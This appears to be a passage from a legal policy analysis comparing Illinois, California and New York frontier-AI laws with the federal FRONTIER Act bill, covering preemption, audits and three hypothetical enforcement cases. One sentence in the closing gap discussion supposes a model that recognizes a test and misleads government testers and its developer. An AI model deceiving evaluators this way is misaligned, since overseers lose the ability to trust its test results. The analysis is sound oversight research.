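By May 1 the developer could owe up to $61 million. If the federal government accepted $50,000 in a binding settlement, Illinois would probably have no case left. If the federal government sued first, Illinois couldn't sue over the same failure while the federal case was pending. States would therefore be a useful backup when federal officials do nothing, but not when federal officials want to protect a company.

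### Complying with a state law through a federal rule

The Illinois Act takes a different approach from preemption. The state's emergency management agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that meets certain conditions, and a developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead of the Act. Breaking the federal rule then also violates the Act, so the state can still penalize a large developer.

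The federal rule must have incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, though the reports needn't go to Illinois. It must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. It must also require large developers to undergo independent audits, under requirements substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Those audits have to cover both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. (Illinois asks a little less of its own auditors.)

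No federal rule seems to qualify for designation by Illinois yet. The June 2026 executive order on testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary and requires no audits. The FRONTIER Act bill would come close, since its incident rules are stricter than Illinois's and its compliance audit is nearly the same. But it wouldn't require audits of every company that Illinois considers large, so the state should designate it only for companies that would face a federal audit.

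SB 53 has a similar but weaker clause. California's Office of Emergency Services "may recognize equivalent federal standards", according to Fisher Phillips' law firm summary, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). The clause concerns incident reporting and doesn't require equivalent audits. Neither California nor New York requires audits, so a federal rule has no audit duty to match in either state. A federal rule that covered only incident reports might therefore qualify as equivalent in California but not in Illinois.

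Illinois can set conditions for voluntarily accepting a federal rule, but Congress can preempt the state's law, including its audit requirement, without meeting those conditions.

### Who wants one national standard

The bill's sponsor, Rep. Obernolte, says it would give developers "clear rules of the road". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Trump administration has pushed harder for preemption. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended preempting both existing and future state AI laws.

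The three state frontier AI laws share most of their wording, and a developer can use one framework for all of them, so the argument that they form a patchwork is weaker than it sounds. Lehane argues more persuasively that outside assessments need consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. A developer that had to open its systems to separate assessors for several states would face a security problem.

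Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53, but Shen and Lim write in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that the company would prefer a consistent federal approach.

OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill. On September 15, 2026, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable that the company supported the proposal for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as support for "parts of" the bill, and as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. In an essay six days earlier, Lehane had urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but he did not name a bill. He also supported more state laws in the meantime, to create a baseline for Congress to adopt. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" and adds that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place", which is hard to reconcile with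 a permanent ban on new state duties.

CSIS argues that states should be allowed to keep regulating because they have tested stricter and milder approaches, and Congress should learn from these experiments instead of treating them as an obstacle. Illinois's audit requirement is a good example of such an experiment. Nobody will know how well it works until at least 2028, and if Congress preempted it before then, the country would lose its first evidence about mandatory frontier audits.

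A federal law could also make a weak rule permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies set safety standards and hold companies to them, which SB 53 doesn't do. The FRONTIER Act bill partly addresses this objection, since the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. But if the Under Secretary set very low requirements, states couldn't make up for them with stronger disclosure or audit rules.

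### The net change for each size of developer

This comparison assumes that the bill replaces the state duties and that both schemes have fully taken effect.

| Developer | Duties under the state laws | Duties under the bill | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small frontier developer under both schemes | Basic transparency report; incident reports | The same, arguably with risk assessments; broader incident reports; daily fines | Stricter |
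| Large under state law only | Framework, risk summaries, registration and Illinois audit | Those of a small developer | No framework and no audit |
| Large under the bill only | Those of a small developer | Framework, risk summaries, registration and compliance audit | Much stricter |
| Large under both, but not very large | Framework, risk summaries, registration and Illinois audit | Similar duties, with minimum requirements for the framework | Somewhat stricter, though the audit covers less |
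| Very large | Framework, risk summaries, registration and Illinois audit | Similar duties, plus adequacy assessments by a federal IVO at least every six months | Much stricter |

A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years is large under state law but not under the federal bill. The retailer with $3 billion in revenue and a $400 million AI budget is an example. Illinois would require it to be audited from 2028. The federal bill would not require it to have a framework or an audit, and section 9 would stop any state from requiring an audit.

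Few such companies may exist today, but a frontier model can cost far less than $1 billion. AI chips doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $140 million, and the price will fall as chips improve. Since the Under Secretary couldn't lower the bill's spending threshold, more companies could fall into this gap over time. Congress could close the gap by also counting a frontier developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

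## Three cases worked through each law

The three cases are hypothetical and set in 2028, when the Illinois audit duty will be in force. Each involves a company large enough for every duty in every law to apply to it. Each law applies as if it were the only one.

The cases apply the FRONTIER Act bill as if Congress had passed it and all its duties had begun. Even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, the duties could hardly all begin before the second half of 2028, because licensing a federal IVO would take time and developers would then have a year to hire one.

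Some of the dates are also assumptions. Compliance auditors deliver their reports on October 2, since neither Illinois law nor the bill sets a deadline. The federal IVO reports every six months, on January 1 and July 1, which is the longest interval the bill allows.

### Case 1: ten test runs and one published score

In February a company tests whether its new model can help with biological weapons. The test has 100 questions, and the company has promised in its framework to add extra safeguards for any model "scoring above 70%". Staff run the test ten times. Eight runs score between 52% and 64%, and the other two score 74% and 76%. On March 1 the company releases the model with ordinary safeguards. In its transparency report, the company gives the average score, 62%, without mentioning the ten runs.

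The two high scores are a better guide to the danger than the average, because staff had given the model better search tools for those runs and a terrorist could do the same. Averaging can be an honest way to reduce noise when scores vary by luck. But if the model's true score were 62% in every run, luck would produce two scores of 74% or more in fewer than 1 in 100 sets of ten runs.

**March 1.** Anyone can compare the 62% with the 70% threshold and see nothing wrong. The bill might have required the company to disclose more, because the text from Rep. Trahan's office requires information on "the results of each such assessment", while the state laws require only summaries. If each run counts as an assessment, the company would have to report on all ten, but it would reply that they were one assessment.

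An independent laboratory could now run its own test, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's o3. But the public version of the model may refuse the questions, and a low score would then prove little.

The scientist who ran the test knows all the facts about it from the first day and, in California and Illinois, could report the ten scores to the attorney general and be protected from retaliation. California's attorney general could probably subpoena the test logs and sue for up to $1 million under the penalty clause in the state's law. The state would argue that the 62% figure was materially misleading. The company would answer that averaging is normal, but it would have to show that leaving out the two runs with better tools was both reasonable and in good faith.

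New York's officials would depend on the same kind of tip, from an employee protected only by the state's general labor law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, lets the state's AI office add reporting requirements, so the office could have avoided this dependence by requiring the score of every run before the model came out.

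Under the bill, the IVO would probably be the first outsider to see the logs. The Under Secretary and the company both receive its report on July 1, four months after the release. The Under Secretary can request the transcripts and order another assessment to repeat the test with the better tools. The company has to describe its corrections to the IVO by July 15 and publish a redacted report by July 31.

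The U.S. attorney general could also sue over the transparency report. If the violation continued every day from March 1, the maximum fine would reach $122 million by July 1. The government would have to prove that the company knowingly conveyed a false impression, which could be difficult if the person who wrote the report had seen only the average.

**October 2.** The Illinois auditor should compare published scores with internal records, but it might not check this score. If the company published 40 scores that year and the auditor checks ten at random, it has a one-in-four chance of checking the biological weapons test. If it finds the two high runs, the state might not receive its redacted copy until November 1, eight months after the release. The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million.

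The federal compliance auditor has a narrower task, but it needs the same logs to check the promise about extra safeguards. It might still find no breach, because the framework doesn't make clear whether one run above 70% is enough to require them.

Both auditors might also arrive after the evidence has been deleted, because none of the four texts requires a company to keep the raw results of its own tests. The company could delete the two high runs in April, before anyone asked for them, and keep a spreadsheet containing only the average. The replication clause that New York dropped would have made that deletion a violation.

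### Case 2: five months of internal use without an assessment

On January 10 a company's staff start using a new model to write software and run experiments. The model is more capable than anything the company sells, and nobody assesses its risks. In its framework, the company promises to assess internal models "where appropriate". On June 10 the staff switch to a successor, and no customer ever uses the first model.

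1. **January 10.** The public learns nothing under any of the four texts, because no transparency report is due until a release.
2. **February 20.** Under the bill, the IVO is monitoring the company's computing records and notices heavy use of a model it has never heard of. If it decides that its January finding of acceptable mitigation is no longer valid, it has until February 27 to tell the Under Secretary and the company. The company must answer the IVO by March 5, and the Under Secretary must have the company's response and the IVO's opinion by March 19.
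3. **April 1.** The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are due. Under the state laws, the company has no assessment of this model to summarize, so it can lawfully leave the model out. Under the bill it arguably needs an assessment, and sending nothing could cost up to $1 million a day.
4. **June 10.** The staff stop using the model. If the company sent the Under Secretary no summary at all, its maximum fine has reached $70 million.
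5. **July 1.** The IVO's regular report is due, three weeks after the risk ended. If the IVO missed the model in February, this is the next fixed date on which the Under Secretary might learn of it.
6. **October 2.** The Illinois auditor reports. If it compared the company's training records with its list of assessed models, it knows that one is missing. The state might not hear about this until November 1, almost five months after the staff stopped using the model.

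A company could avoid the federal fine on April 1 by sending a summary covering only its older models. The Under Secretary would notice if no summary arrived, but could not tell from the summary itself that the newest model was missing.

The state laws are stronger here because their broader false-statement rules could make a summary unlawful if it appears to cover all the company's internal models but omits the most dangerous one. The bill's own false-statement rule wouldn't apply to the summary, so federal officials would have to rely on the general crime of lying to a federal agency.

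The states' case is also harder to make because the framework promises assessments only "where appropriate". The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the company to describe how it reviews assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". This seems to imply that an assessment exists, but the section requires only the description. The bill's framework must cover how the company assesses whether "each model" has a dangerous capability, which gives the company less room to limit assessments to "where appropriate". This wording partly makes up for the bill's lack of a separate topic on internal risks.

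An employee who reported the missing assessment might not have legal protection. If the framework permits skipping the assessment, the employee can't point to a violation. The special whistleblower rules in California and Illinois would then apply only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model was dangerous, and the company never ran the tests that could show that.

So only the bill gives officials a realistic chance of acting while staff are still using the model, and only if the IVO notices it. If the IVO found the model in February, the Under Secretary could order an assessment at once. Under the state laws, any case would probably concern a model the company had already retired.

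### Case 3: a threshold that no model can reach

On January 1 a company publishes a clear and complete framework. It divides the making of a biological weapon into twelve steps, three of which are physical laboratory work. Extra safeguards apply only if a model can complete all twelve without human help. A model that produces only text can't do the laboratory steps, so the framework will never require the extra safeguards for it.

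The company then does what it promised. It tests its new model in April and finds that the model completes all nine planning steps. On May 1 it releases the model with ordinary safeguards and accurately publishes the result as nine out of twelve, which is below the threshold.

**January 1.** Any biologist who reads the framework can see on the first day that the model's help with nine of the steps could be enough for a catastrophe, because a person with a laboratory can do the other three, which are physical. The biologist can publish an article criticizing the framework, and officials in all three states can read it, but those officials have little power to change the threshold.

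An attorney general could argue that the company's framework doesn't comply with the state laws. Those laws require a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and they define that risk to include expert-level assistance with a biological weapon. The company's threshold doesn't cover assistance at all. The company would reply that the law lets it choose its own threshold and requires only a description, and it would probably win. New York's requirement to describe thresholds "in detail" wouldn't help the attorney general much, because this threshold is already detailed.

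Under the bill, the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks might already rule out such a threshold. If they do, federal staff could object in January, four months before the model goes on sale. It is less clear whether they could fine the company. The fines in section 4 of the bill are for violating "this section", while the minimum requirements come from regulations under section 3. The government would argue that those regulations spell out what section 4 requires of a framework. Congress could settle this by mentioning the regulations in the penalty clause.

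**May 1.** The transparency report gives the states a second chance, depending on how the company words it. The company can truthfully say that the model did not reach the company's threshold. If it also says that the model poses no catastrophic risk, it would struggle to show that this claim was reasonable if it knew the model could complete every planning step. A good lawyer would therefore remove the claim before publication.

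**July 1.** The IVO reports that the threshold is useless, but it may still have to find the company's mitigation acceptable. Suppose the benefits and the possible loss match the earlier example, where the break-even probability was 0.4%. If the IVO puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.2%, largely because of the ordinary safeguards, the model passes.

If the IVO instead puts the probability at 1%, the model fails. The IVO recommends a threshold based on how much the model helps a person with basic laboratory training. The company replies by July 15 that it prefers its own threshold, and by July 22 the IVO calls that reply inadequate. By July 31 the Under Secretary has the whole exchange and the public has a redacted report. But the bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendation, and the model stays on sale.

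The Under Secretary could respond by tightening the minimum requirements for everyone, but the bill requires each regulation to go through the ordinary federal process, which normally means publishing a proposal and considering public comments. A proposal in September might become a binding rule in spring 2029, and by then the company may have released two more models under the same threshold.

An emergency order would be faster, and the Secretary of Commerce may be able to issue one even if the harm is years away. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending. This model would then qualify as soon as the Secretary had adequate evidence that it could materially contribute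 to an attack. A court might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", especially as the bill allows some orders without advance notice. Congress should specify which meaning it intends, because the literal one would turn an emergency power into a general power to restrict dangerous models.

**October 2.** Both compliance auditors find that the company followed its framework. The Illinois General Assembly lets an auditor recommend ways to improve compliance, but this company already complies fully. By November 1 the company publishes a clean audit report, which may make customers more confident in the model.

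If the company had $4 billion in revenue over three years instead of more than $5 billion, it wouldn't count as very large under the bill, so it wouldn't need an IVO. Unless the minimum requirements ruled out the threshold, the clean compliance audit would be the only outside judgment the bill required.

### The seven gaps and the seven mechanisms

The table uses the strongest version of each mechanism in any of the laws or bills, on the assumption that competent, honest people carry it out. For example, the version of auditor licensing is the federal IVO license, and the version of direct government testing is the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. "Closed" means the mechanism would reliably reveal the problem or remove its cause. "Narrowed" means it would sometimes help, and "untouched" means it would do little or nothing by itself.

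| Gap | Publication | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment | Auditor licensing | Incident and internal-use reports | Unredacted access | Direct government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Untouched |
| Accuracy | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Adherence | Narrowed | Closed | Narrowed | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched |
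| Adequacy | Narrowed | Untouched | Narrowed | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Coverage | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched | Narrowed | Untouched | Narrowed |
| Independence | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched | Narrowed | Closed |
| Regulator information | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |

Only two of the 49 cells are "closed", and a skeptic could dispute both. A compliance audit closes the adherence gap only for promises specific enough to check, and an auditor who checks only samples can miss a single broken promise.

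Government testing closes the independence gap because the testers don't depend on the developer for income. Some may hope to work for the developer later, but that is a weaker pressure than an auditor's fear of losing a client that provides half its revenue.

Several other cells could reasonably go the other way:

- **Adequacy and the adequacy assessment.** This cell might seem an obvious "closed". But in the third case, the IVO's verdict depended on whether it put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.2% or 1%, and it had no reliable way to tell these apart.
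- **Adequacy and the compliance audit.** An auditor can criticize weak internal controls but has no duty to ask whether a danger threshold makes sense.
- **Accuracy and government testing.** Officials with the weights could repeat the biological weapons test with better tools and get 75%. They couldn't learn from the model how many times the company had run the test, and a model that recognizes a test could mislead them as easily as it misleads its developer.
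- **Adherence and internal-use reports.** A missing summary can show that a company skipped an assessment it had promised. This works only if officials know that the model exists.
- **Adequacy and incident reports.** An incident can reveal a weak safeguard, but usually after the safeguard has failed.
- **Disclosure and unredacted access.** The public doesn't get the full report. Officials who have read it can challenge a redaction that goes too far, so the public may eventually see more.
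- **Coverage and unredacted access.** Officials can request the materials behind an IVO's report. If the IVO never found the secret model, those materials won't mention it.

The licensing column is nearly empty because licensing an auditor does not, by itself, subject any developer to a check. Licensing does make the adequacy assessment more trustworthy, and without it several of the "narrowed" cells in the adequacy assessment column would be doubtful.

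The mechanisms are also more effective together than their separate cells show. In the first case, an IVO with the test logs, an Under Secretary who can read them and an order to repeat the test would together probably expose the two high runs. They would still fail to do so if the company had deleted the logs and the second team used the weaker search tools.
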